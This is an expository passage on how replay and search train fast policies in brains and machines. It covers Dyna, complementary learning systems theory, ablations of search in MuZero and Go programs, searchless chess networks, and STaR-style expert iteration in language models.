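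Antonov and colleagues fitted the agent to each person's choices. For 20 people, the fitted agent replayed often enough that its replay might be measurable, and it favoured moves that had been mistakes. On average, replay raised the probability of an optimal choice by about 5%. Replay made choices worse for two of the 20. Both had very high rates of forgetting in the model, so rehearsal trained the fast policy on bad information.

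These benefits were found in the fitted agents. Nobody measured a change in people's stored values, and a different model might also fit their choices. Antonov and colleagues assumed that need was equal for all states, so their results bear only on gain. Still, the results show that what is worth rehearsing depends on how the learner forgets, and that rehearsing from a poorly remembered model can do harm.

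### Rehearsal for goals not yet known

An agent can use gain and need to prioritise replay only if it knows what it wants. A rat that has explored a maze without finding food has no reward to pass back, so every gain is zero, even though knowing the routes would help it once food appeared. In some recordings, the replayed destinations also lag behind the animal's current goals, which fits poorly with the idea that replay is planning for a present goal.

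Sagiv, Akam and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown*, develop the idea that replay builds a map of routes. Their agent stores a separate set of values for each place that might become a goal, as if the reward were there. They call this a geodesic representation. In the row of three states, the agent can learn that going on from A is the way to C before there has ever been a reward at C. The gain of a replay depends on how much it improves the route to each possible goal and how likely that goal is. When a reward appears, the agent can use the values for that place immediately. If it estimates the likelihood of goals from past experience, it will keep rehearsing routes to an old goal for some time after the reward has moved, which would explain the lag.

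*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) proposes a related theory, in which replay assembles a map from reusable parts. The paper tests the theory on recordings from an earlier study, in which animals searched for a reward whose location changed and then returned to a fixed home well. According to the theory, replay builds a map that lets the animal return to the home well from wherever the search has taken it, without planning the route again.

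An agent's uncertainty about its world can matter as much as its uncertainty about its goals. *Exploring replay* (2025) extends gain and need to an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings, and which can benefit from rehearsing a route through places it has never visited. Other work proposes that replay preserves memories. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After feedback, however, their replay favoured paths they had visited less often in the recent past. A theory that ranks every replay by its effect on the next few choices would not obviously predict this preference after feedback.

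### What makes Dyna a teacher

*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* stresses that a Dyna agent does no planning between seeing its situation and acting. Planning can therefore affect its behaviour only by changing the stored values. In the teaching analogy, the teacher is the model together with the update rule, and the student is the table of stored values.

In Dyna, the search that trains the stored values looks only one step ahead at a time. The term max Q(s′, a′) takes the highest stored value among the actions available in the next state. Sutton describes the process as a series of shallow searches that ends with the same result as a deep one. According to *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, the agent's actions will eventually be optimal however extensive a search the task requires. That guarantee covers agents that keep a separate entry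 for every situation. Larger tasks require a trained approximation instead of a table, and the agent is then limited by how good the approximation is. The search also depends on the values it trains, because each target includes a stored value that may be wrong.

The agents in Sutton's maze experiment differed only in how much they rehearsed per real step, so the comparison meets the requirement of equal real experience. It shows that rehearsal speeds up learning, but not that it raises the final level of performance, because the agent without rehearsal was also finding shorter and shorter routes.

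Replaying raw experience is a weaker case than using a model. If nothing ever changes and each action always has the same result, a complete set of remembered steps contains everything a model would. But a model that generalises can also estimate the results of actions the agent has never tried, which memory can't supply.

Replaying memories and simulating with a model also give different results when the world changes. After the sugar made the rat ill, rehearsing the left-hand run could correct the run's stored value only because the rat's model combined the old route with the sugar's new value. A rat that replays the original run exactly as it happened still counts the pellet as worth 4, so it keeps turning left.

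## Complementary learning systems: how the hippocampus may train the neocortex

Dyna trains a table, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. The brain instead stores knowledge in connections between neurons. Many items share the same connections, as they share the weights in AlphaZero's network, so learning a new fact can damage knowledge of old ones. According to complementary learning systems theory, mammals avoid this damage by having two stores. The hippocampus records an event after one or a few exposures and then replays it to the neocortex, which learns a little each time.

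McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out the theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* and described the hippocampus as a teacher of the neocortex. In this theory, "fast" and "slow" refer to how quickly each memory system learns, not how quickly it answers. The hippocampus learns fast, while the neocortex learns slowly but can eventually answer without the hippocampus.

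### What happens when a network learns about penguins

McClelland and colleagues used a neural network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Its input is a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its output should be every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". The connection weights start at random values. After each fact, the program compares the output with the correct answer and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

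After 500 passes through the facts, the network represented similar things with similar patterns of activity. The patterns for the two birds were close together, those for the fish were nearby, and those for the trees and flowers were further off, although nobody had programmed these groups. The groups let the network generalise. When the researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only that it was a bird, the network also gave correct answers about what sparrows have and can do.

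They then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, repeatedly. In interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin facts with all the old ones. The focused network learned about the penguin much faster, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish swim, but its answers about birds became much worse. The interleaved network took longer to learn about the penguin and forgot almost nothing.

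This loss of old knowledge is called catastrophic interference, and a much smaller network can show how it arises. Suppose the network scores a bird's ability to fly by adding two weights, one shared by all birds and one specific to the species. The correct score is 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. If all weights start at 0, training on four flying species brings the shared weight to 0.8 and each species' own weight to 0.2. The penguin's own weight is still 0, so its first score is 0.8.

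| | Shared weight | Robin's own weight | Penguin's own weight | Robin's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penguin | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| After the penguin alone | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After the penguin mixed with the four others | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 | 0 |

When training uses only the penguin, it divides the correction equally between the shared weight and the penguin's own weight, and the lower shared weight makes the robin's score less accurate. When training also keeps including the robin, the robin's error pushes the shared weight back up, until the weights reach values that work for all five birds.

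Giving every species its own weight would avoid interference, but a new bird would then start at 0 instead of 0.8, and the network would have to learn from scratch whether it flies. Early remedies for catastrophic interference often reduced the overlap between items in this way. According to *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, they helped in particular cases but didn't solve the problem in general.

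People don't forget so drastically. In one standard experiment, they learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, they can still recall more than half of the first. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a network the same task in 1989, it lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* likewise argues that a network that recognises spoken words would overwrite old ones if it were trained on a new word alone, yet people can pick up some aspects of a new word quickly.

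### Why the cortex should learn slowly

Interleaving works only if each change is small. McClelland and colleagues give two reasons, and the first is statistical. Each experience is one sample from the world, and a learner that wants to know what is generally true has to average over many samples. A simple rule for doing this is

w ← w + ε (x − w)

where w is the weight, x the latest observation and ε the learning rate. Suppose nine birds in ten can fly, and x is 1 for a bird that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. With ε at 1, the weight records only the last bird, so it is always 0 or 1. In the long run, its average is 0.9 for any learning rate, but its typical distance from 0.9 (the standard deviation) falls from 0.30 when ε is 1 to 0.07 when ε is 0.1 and 0.02 when ε is 0.01.

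The second reason applies to networks with several layers, where the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. A change to one weight that would reduce the error by itself can therefore increase it when all the weights change at once. Small steps let the network recalculate the best direction before its weights have moved far in a wrong one.

The disadvantage is that a slow learner can't benefit from a single event. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal needs to avoid the place from then on, before it has had enough encounters to estimate the danger reliably.

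### How the hippocampus stores and replays events

The hippocampus can learn from one event because it gives each event its own pattern of activity. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 0.5 to 1% of neurons are active at one time in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that does most to separate similar events, compared with about 10% in the higher visual areas of the cortex. If two random patterns each use 1% of the neurons, only about 1% of the neurons in one pattern also belong to the other. Large changes to the connections within one pattern therefore do little harm to other patterns.

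Those changes also let part of a pattern restore the whole, so the sight of the watering hole brings back the memory of the lion. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus can restore patterns without a cue. In recordings from rodents, these replays run about 20 times faster than the original events, which leaves time for many repetitions in one period of sleep. According to the theory, connections from the hippocampus back to the cortex then reactivate the cortical pattern from the event, and each reactivation slightly changes the cortical weights.

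Replaying only the new event would amount to focused learning. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the old examples could come from everyday experience, from reminiscence, or from spontaneous activity in the cortex itself. In 2016, Kumaran and colleagues still considered it an open question which memories the brain mixes with a new one. Machine learning uses a similar remedy. The networks that learned to play Space Invaders and Breakout store recent play in a memory buffer and replay it in mixed order, and Kumaran told R&D World that the theory inspired parts of these networks.

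### Evidence from memory loss

The main evidence in 1995 came from damage to the hippocampus. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could no longer remember new events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he seemed to have kept older ones. This pattern, in which recent memories suffer more than old ones, is called graded retrograde amnesia. We would expect it if the hippocampus had finished training the cortex on the old memories but not on the recent ones.

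Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow tested this in rats in 1992. They put each rat in an unfamiliar chamber and gave it 15 pairings of a tone with a shock. They destroyed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, and after another week they put the rat back in the chamber. Rats that had lost the hippocampus after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber. The longer the hippocampus had stayed intact, the more fear the rats showed.

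This rise rules out the simpler explanation that the brain stores each memory in the hippocampus and the neocortex at once and the hippocampal copy fades sooner. If so, rats with hippocampal damage might do as well as healthy rats on old memories, but they would never do better on old memories than on recent ones.

McClelland and colleagues describe the process with two equations. The hippocampal trace, H, shrinks by a fixed proportion each day, and the cortical trace, K, changes by

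ΔK = C · H · (1 − K) − D · K

where C is the rate of consolidation (the transfer of memories to the cortex) and D the rate of cortical forgetting. For Kim and Fanselow's rats, the best fit had H starting at 0.8 and shrinking by about 5% a day, K starting at 0.03, C at 0.04 and D at 0.011. With these values, K is 0.06 after one day and 0.34 after 28 days, while H has fallen to 0.20. A rat that loses its hippocampus on day 28 therefore keeps more than five times as much as one that loses it on day 1.

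The evidence from other species was weaker. In a 1990 experiment, monkeys learned which object in each of 100 pairs hid food, and surgeons then removed the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex. The monkeys later chose correctly a little over 60% of the time for pairs they had learned a week before surgery and about 70% of the time for pairs learned 11 weeks before. Guessing would give 50%. McClelland and colleagues call these data noisy. In people, the best figures came from patients who answered questions about past television programmes after receiving electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The therapy affects more than the hippocampus, and the patients' depression may have kept them from learning much about the most recent programmes.

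These experiments also can't show what an intact hippocampus does. Separate evidence for replay came from rats, in which hippocampal neurons that fired together during exploration also fired together in the sleep that followed, but not in the sleep before. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence that the hippocampus reactivates patterns in the cortex. Kumaran and colleagues later cited recordings of coordinated replay in the hippocampus and cortex, and experiments in which disrupting the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry replay impaired consolidation in rats.

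### Do memories ever leave the hippocampus?

In the theory's original form, the cortex could eventually hold any memory without the hippocampus. Multiple trace theory is the main rival. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* explains that, in this rival theory, each act of remembering stores a new trace in the hippocampus, so an old memory has many traces there. On this view, knowledge of facts can become independent of the hippocampus, but vivid memory of an event always depends on it. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* adds that consolidation includes changes within single neurons and single brain regions, as well as any transfer between regions.

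The disagreement may be partly about what counts as the same memory. A person who has lost her hippocampus may still know that she once lived in Paris but not be able to relive a day there. Multiple trace theory implies that the cortex doesn't end up with a complete copy of the memory, but the hippocampus could still have taught the cortex the fact through replay while keeping the details.

Researchers have used models of sleep to try to reconcile the two views. In *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, the hippocampus and cortex influence each other's replay, and experiences compete for a limited number of replays during deep sleep. A recent or important experience can therefore take replays from another, even an unrelated one. The model reproduces some of the recordings that other researchers had taken as support for multiple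 trace theory.

Behavioural changes after a night's sleep are harder to interpret. Some studies report that people become better at linking separate facts after one night, and researchers often attribute this to rapid transfer to the cortex. Kumaran and colleagues point out that sleep might instead strengthen the traces in the hippocampus, which would have much the same effect on behaviour.

### Repetition and reactivation at rest

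Yu, Zadbood and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition dynamically and rapidly increases cortical, but not hippocampal, offline reactivation*, looked for reactivation within minutes of learning. Twenty-nine people studied pairs of words and pictures in a brain scanner, some pairs once and others three times, and then rested. The researchers compared brain activity at each moment of rest with activity during each study trial. They counted a reactivation when the similarity was well above its level in a rest period before learning.

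People later chose the right picture for 90% of the repeated pairs and 69% of the pairs seen once (guessing would give 25%). The hippocampus reactivated repeated pairs about as often as pairs seen once. All three cortical regions that the researchers had selected reactivated repeated pairs more often, by roughly 4 to 10 scans per rest period on average. Joint reactivation in the hippocampus and certain cortical regions also increased.

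The result is consistent with the cortex accumulating small changes with each presentation, and Yu and colleagues suggest that repetition speeds up consolidation. But it doesn't show that the hippocampus caused the cortical reactivation, since a cortical pattern might persist or recur without the hippocampus after three presentations. The contrast between cortex and hippocampus was also only borderline in at least one region. The memory test came immediately after the rest, so it couldn't show whether the cortex had learned to retrieve the pairs without the hippocampus.

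### When new facts fit old knowledge

The strongest challenge to the idea that the cortex learns slowly came from an experiment with rats in an arena with food at fixed places. A flavour in the start box, such as banana, indicated where the food was on that run. The rats needed several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places. They then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered both pairs after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats given new pairs in an unfamiliar arena didn't learn them as quickly.

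Kumaran and colleagues explain this with the same network that learned about penguins. The network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, without damaging old knowledge and at the same low learning rate as before. It needed slow, interleaved training to learn about a bird that could swim but not fly. The penguin was unusually hard to learn because it contradicted what the network had already learned about birds. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory so that the speed of cortical learning depends on how well new information fits existing knowledge.

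The hippocampus may still train the neocortex in the easy case. Rats without a hippocampus could not learn the new pairs at all, and two days would leave time for many replays.

### Replay that favours important events

In a second revision, Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hippocampus should favour replaying events that matter to the animal, such as a child's one encounter with an aggressive dog among many friendly ones. If it replayed events in proportion to how often they happened, the cortex would learn their true frequencies. Suppose instead that the child has met 100 dogs and her hippocampus replays the aggressive one ten times as often as each of the others. That dog then makes up about 9% of the replays instead of 1%, and the cortex learns to be more wary of dogs than the true frequency of aggressive ones would warrant.

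Such a bias is useful if a bite is much worse than a missed chance to stroke a dog. Mattar and Daw's gain and need are one way to calculate how large the bias should be. The bias can also become too large. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder, repeated reactivation may let one terrible event dominate what a person has learned.

### When the cortex should stop learning

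Too much replay can cause what statisticians call overfitting and make the cortex's predictions worse, even when every replay is accurate. Suppose a rat has found water on three trips, each time in a ravine and on a windy day. Ravines do predict water, but the wind was a coincidence. If the hippocampus keeps replaying the same three trips, the cortex will also learn to associate wind with water, and it will make worse predictions on the next trip.

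In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) analysed the problem with three linked networks. A "teacher" network represents the environment and produces noisy examples. A "notebook" represents the hippocampus and stores the examples after one exposure. A "student" represents the cortex and learns from the notebook's replays, so the notebook does what McClelland and colleagues called teaching.

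The student in the simulations had 100 inputs, and the notebook held 100 examples. When the examples contained no noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new cases. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, these predictions improved at first and then got worse, although the student kept getting better at recalling the old examples. When the signal was a twentieth as strong as the noise, almost any replay made the predictions worse.

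Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory when further consolidation would harm generalisation. Predictable parts of experience would then move to the cortex, while unpredictable details would stay in the hippocampus, which would explain why some memories always depend on it. The brain would need to estimate how predictable its experience is. It could do this by keeping some memories out of training and testing the cortex's predictions against them, or by tracking how quickly the cortex learns at first. Both methods worked in simulations, but that doesn't show that the brain uses either.

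### Replay that trains a generative network

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, represent the cortex with a different kind of network, a generative one, which learns to compress an image into a few underlying features and rebuild the image from them. Their hippocampal network stored 10,000 simple images after one exposure to each. When given random input, it reproduced stored images, and these trained the generative network. After training, the generative network could complete a partial image by itself. It could also produce images it had never seen, which is how Spens and Burgess model imagination.

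Such a network rebuilds a memory from what is typical, so its errors tend towards the typical. For example, a person might remember books in an office that had none. In an extended version of the model, the hippocampus preserves unusual details by storing in detail only what the generative network predicts badly. After a walk in a forest, it would store a strange animal in detail and the trees only as the concept "forest". *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* applies a similar scheme to stories, with the cortex training on its own reconstructions of past events. Distortions build up over time, as they do in human memory.

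Replay might not need to resemble any particular event. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* reports simulations in which a model of the visual system replayed typical examples of each category, using a set of 117,000 photographs. The results suggest that people improve their knowledge of categories by replaying imagined examples, although nobody has observed such replay directly.

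### Remembered examples and better actions

In all these models, the hippocampus trains the cortex on remembered examples of what the world is like. Unlike the expert in expert iteration, it doesn't search for better actions.

Some hippocampal replay goes beyond remembered events. Kumaran and colleagues cite recordings in which replay joined parts of separate routes into a new shortcut. Such a shortcut could be a useful training example. But complementary learning systems theory doesn't include a step that compares several routes and trains the cortex on the best one.

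In this theory, replay has a clearer role in preparing for deliberation. As the cortex learns from replay which things go together and which tend to follow others, it acquires much of the model that a later search will need.

Deliberation could also train the cortex through memory. If a chess player works out a smothered mate without playing it, her hippocampus may store the line she calculated as it would any other experience, and replay could then train her cortex on it. The theory allows for this, but the experiments supporting the theory don't test it. They measured how well animals and people remembered shocks, flavours, objects, television programmes and word pairs, and none of the tasks required deliberation.

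## Experiments on game-playing programs with search added or removed

A programmer can train a program without search, or train it with search and then remove the search before testing. An experimenter can't do the same with a brain, for example by removing only a chess player's ability to calculate during a year of practice and then restoring it for the final game.

Search can help a program by supplying its training targets, choosing its moves during training, or choosing its moves after training. Supplying targets teaches the program directly, choosing moves during training teaches it only through experience, and choosing moves after training doesn't teach it at all. AlphaZero and MuZero use search in all three ways, so their success alone doesn't show which use matters.

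### MuZero with parts of its search removed

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the three uses of search in MuZero, the DeepMind program that learns its own model. They used eight tasks. Two were 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Three were the video games Hero, Ms. Pacman and Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. In the other three, the program controlled a simulated body. Cheetah had to run, Humanoid had to stand up, and Acrobot, a jointed pendulum, had to swing up and balance.

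The team trained five versions of the program on each task. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

| Version | Source of training targets | Who picks moves in training | Who picks moves at test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal search | One-step lookahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Targets only | Full search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
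| Training moves only | One-step lookahead | Full search | Network | 66.7% |
| Targets and training moves | Full search | Full search | Network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

In the targets-only version, the network picks every move, and search affects it only through the training targets. Its lead over the minimal version is therefore evidence that training on search results can improve a fast policy even if the agent never acts on them. The lead may overstate this effect, because the minimal version also trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while the others trained theirs to predict five.

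Using search to pick training moves and using it to supply training targets were about equally valuable on their own, and combining them helped more, but which mattered more depended on the task. In Sokoban, the program solved no puzzles when search only picked its training moves, but it scored 69.4% when search only supplied the targets. In Acrobot, the targets-only version learned nothing, while the version with searched training moves scored 27.7%. A poor model was part of the problem in Acrobot. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the program's observations, the targets-only version began to earn reward.

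In Hero and Minipacman, the programs that used search only to pick training moves scored slightly higher than full MuZero. The better experience from those moves was enough in these games, and using deep search to produce training targets added nothing.

### Why search mattered less at test time

The median program lost about ten points when search was removed after training, and over forty more when search was also left out of training. A likely reason is that a search at test time improves one decision and is then discarded, while a search during training changes weights that the network uses in many similar situations. By the end of training, the network already makes most of the choices that search would lead to.

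The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. Without search at test time, the Acrobot score fell to 32.6% of the full program's, and the Go score to 55.5%. The win rate in Go against Pachi, a program that plays at the level of a strong amateur, fell from 72% to 40%. The drop was smaller in Sokoban, where the share of solved puzzles fell from 97% to 85%. Some of these losses may be due to the way moves were chosen rather than the lack of lookahead. The versions without search drew each move at random according to the network's probabilities, so they sometimes made moves that the network rated poorly.

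More search at test time often failed to help. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained programs up to 625 simulations per move, although most had trained with 50 or fewer. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 points below that of the ordinary program, perhaps because errors in the model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised the median by only about two points.

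Networks trained on searches only two steps deep still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search gave better results in both games. As in Dyna, many shallow searches can together have the effect of a deep one.

### Training inside a learned model

When acting in the real task, the Dreamer programs choose actions directly from a learned policy, without search. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learns a model from its experience. It then uses the model to simulate short sequences of actions from situations it has already encountered, and trains its policy and values on the predicted rewards. With the same settings throughout, it learned a wide range of tasks, and it collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

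Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), separates imagined practice from real practice more sharply. It learned a model of Minecraft and a first policy from recordings of people playing, then improved the policy inside the model. It obtained diamonds without practising in the real game, so its improvement over the first policy can't have come from new rewards there.

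In both programs, the policy learns by imagined trial and error. The policy chooses actions, the model predicts what follows, and training makes the more rewarding actions more likely. Neither program uses tree search to compare the alternatives at each step. These programs show that a model can train a capable fast policy, but they don't show how much search at test time would add.

### How much search a trained network replaces

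AlphaGo Zero shows how much a strong network can still gain from search. Silver and colleagues entered the full program and its network alone in a tournament with five seconds per move. The network alone, which played the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055 Elo, while the full program reached 5,185. A gap of 2,130 points means the network would almost never beat the program that had trained it.

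The newer network, looking at each position once without search, was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan scored 3,144 in the same tournament while searching on 176 graphics processors.

In the Hex experiment, the apprentice matched the search that had trained it, but that search stayed fixed. AlphaGo Zero's search improves as its network does, so the network can learn a great deal from the search and still play much worse than it does.

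In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training and search can replace each other. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards of up to nine by nine cells and varied the amount of computation in training and in play. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. A program that needed 150 simulations per move would need only about 10 after ten times as much training. Search can be reduced this way until only a single network evaluation per move remains. Jones measured this rate on small boards, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in chess or Go.

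Search greatly strengthened a recent chess program, but with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that its network plays at 1,658 Elo without search and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points. Even with 100,000 searches, a much smaller network distilled from the large one reached 2,873, which is below the large network's rating with only 10,000.

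### A chess student that never searches

In most of these programs, the student helps to choose the positions it learns from. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, instead used a fixed teacher, the leading chess engine Stockfish 16, to analyse positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine more than 24 years.

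The team then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million adjustable weights. It plays by predicting the value of each legal move and choosing the move with the highest prediction. It never played a game in training and learned which moves are good only from Stockfish's evaluations.

The student reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711, a gap that implies the student would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. The student solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the teacher. Memorization can't explain the student's puzzle score, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

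The two ratings for the student come from different groups of opponents, so they can't be compared directly. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who studied its games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. When the student's top five moves all seemed certain to win, it had trouble sticking to one way of finishing the game, so the team let Stockfish confirm that the position was winning and choose among those moves.

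Giving the teacher, Stockfish, 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50 made little difference to a small student model, whose puzzle accuracy stayed at about 83 to 85%. The quality of the search was probably no longer the main limit for that student.

The small student also depended heavily on familiar positions. Its rating against programs on Lichess was 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. The rules for moving the pieces are almost the same, so the rating of a player who could work out consequences from any position should drop less. But Ruoss and colleagues did not rate Stockfish in the shuffled game, so we don't know how much of the drop is due to the lack of search.

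### Values, action values or moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three kinds of training target: the chance of winning from a position (state value), the chance of winning after a particular move (action value), and the teacher's best move alone. They trained small networks on each kind and rated them against each other, with the rating of the network trained on best moves set to 0.

| Target | Same number of games | Same number of training examples |
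|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks trained on the same games, the one trained on action values performed much better than the others, but it also had about 30 times as many examples, one for each legal move. When each network trained on 40 million examples, action values no longer outperformed state values, though both still performed much better than move targets.

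A training target that gives only the teacher's best move leaves out how good that move is and how much worse the others are. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a target giving the teacher's probability for every move would close most of the gap. In Hex, training on each move's share of the search visits had a similar but smaller advantage over training on the chosen move alone.

The tournament also included networks from AlphaZero, which had learned through self-play, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method.

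| Program | Move probabilities alone | Values alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The values-alone players evaluate the position after every legal move, so they use a small amount of lookahead. Leela's values-alone player came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with full search, which suggests that a better-trained network can replace much of the search in a weaker program. But Leela still gained 440 points when it searched.

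### Chess without search in 2026

Chess networks have since become stronger and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million weights on games that Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The network learned to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games. On a scale that fixes the older student's rating at 2299, the network is rated 2374 when it plays its most probable move and 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move. Playing the most probable move takes less than a fiftieth of the computation the older student needs per move.

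Titles such as "grandmaster" may overstate how well these networks play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from fast online play, and that nobody has tested these networks in long tournament games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only other record against a person, a 5–0 win by Leela's network without search over an opponent rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level.

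The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists on 19 April 2026. Those ratings use a different scale from the searchless ones, so the two can't be compared directly. Monroe and colleagues found that the better network also added more than 100 Elo to Leela with search.

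Long forced lines remain difficult without search. The network that Miłosz and colleagues tested, the same one that scored 2374, solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6% with a checkmate in three and 58.0% with a checkmate in five. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move keeps the forced mate, so the chance of failure grows with the length of the line. In 71% of the network's failures on a larger set of puzzles, it had ranked the right move second. Researchers have separately examined the network's activity to study whether it looks ahead internally.

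Training a network to imitate a search also prepares it imperfectly for playing without one, and Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons. A searching player can spread its visits over several moves because it will check them, while a searchless player has to commit to one. A searchless player also makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it reaches positions that are rare in the teacher's games. To correct both problems, the researchers had the network play against itself without search and trained it on its own estimates of how each move changed its chances.

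The best version was only about 17 Elo stronger than the original, with a margin of error of 8, and it was the best of many, so luck probably accounts for some of its lead. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8% of puzzles, the most in the study, but lost 258 Elo in play. A fast policy can therefore learn the answers to one kind of problem while getting worse at the game as a whole.

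### Blind spots that search does not repair

Search uses the network's value estimates for the positions it reaches, so errors in those estimates can lead to bad moves. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tried every move in turn and ignored the network's move probabilities. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, looking one step ahead at all five and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than using the policy with no search at all. The program had rarely taken the bad actions in training, so its value estimates for the situations that followed them were unreliable, and the search chose actions whose value it had overestimated.

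Results were similar in unfamiliar mazes. Programs trained on a few Minipacman mazes did slightly better in new ones when they used search, especially with the exact simulator. They still performed well below programs trained directly on the new kind of maze. The exact simulator correctly predicted the result of each move, but the programs evaluated those results with values learned in the old mazes.

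An opponent can look for such weaknesses on purpose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by letting KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved.

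More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most of its games when KataGo searched millions of positions per move. Extra search helps only if it reaches far enough ahead for the capture to become obvious. Until then, the network still rates the stones as safe. Training can leave such an error uncorrected as long as self-play rarely reaches the positions that would expose it.

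## Experiments that train language models to answer without written reasoning

A language model can deliberate by writing out its reasoning, much as a chess program does by searching a tree of moves. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, or run through the layers of its network. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can use thousands of passes on a question, and each step can build on earlier ones. A model that answers immediately has to do all the work in a single pass.

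Researchers train models on written reasoning either to improve the reasoning, so that the model still writes it out but is right more often, or to make writing it out unnecessary. Only the second produces a fast policy.

### Expert iteration without a tree

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, serves the first purpose. In STaR and its successors, the model writes reasoned solutions to problems with known answers. A program discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer, trains the model on the rest, and repeats the process with the improved model.

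This is expert iteration, with repeated sampling and an answer check in place of tree search. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Sampling and checking therefore solve the problem much more often than a single attempt does, and training on the correct solutions raises the model's single-attempt success rate towards that level.

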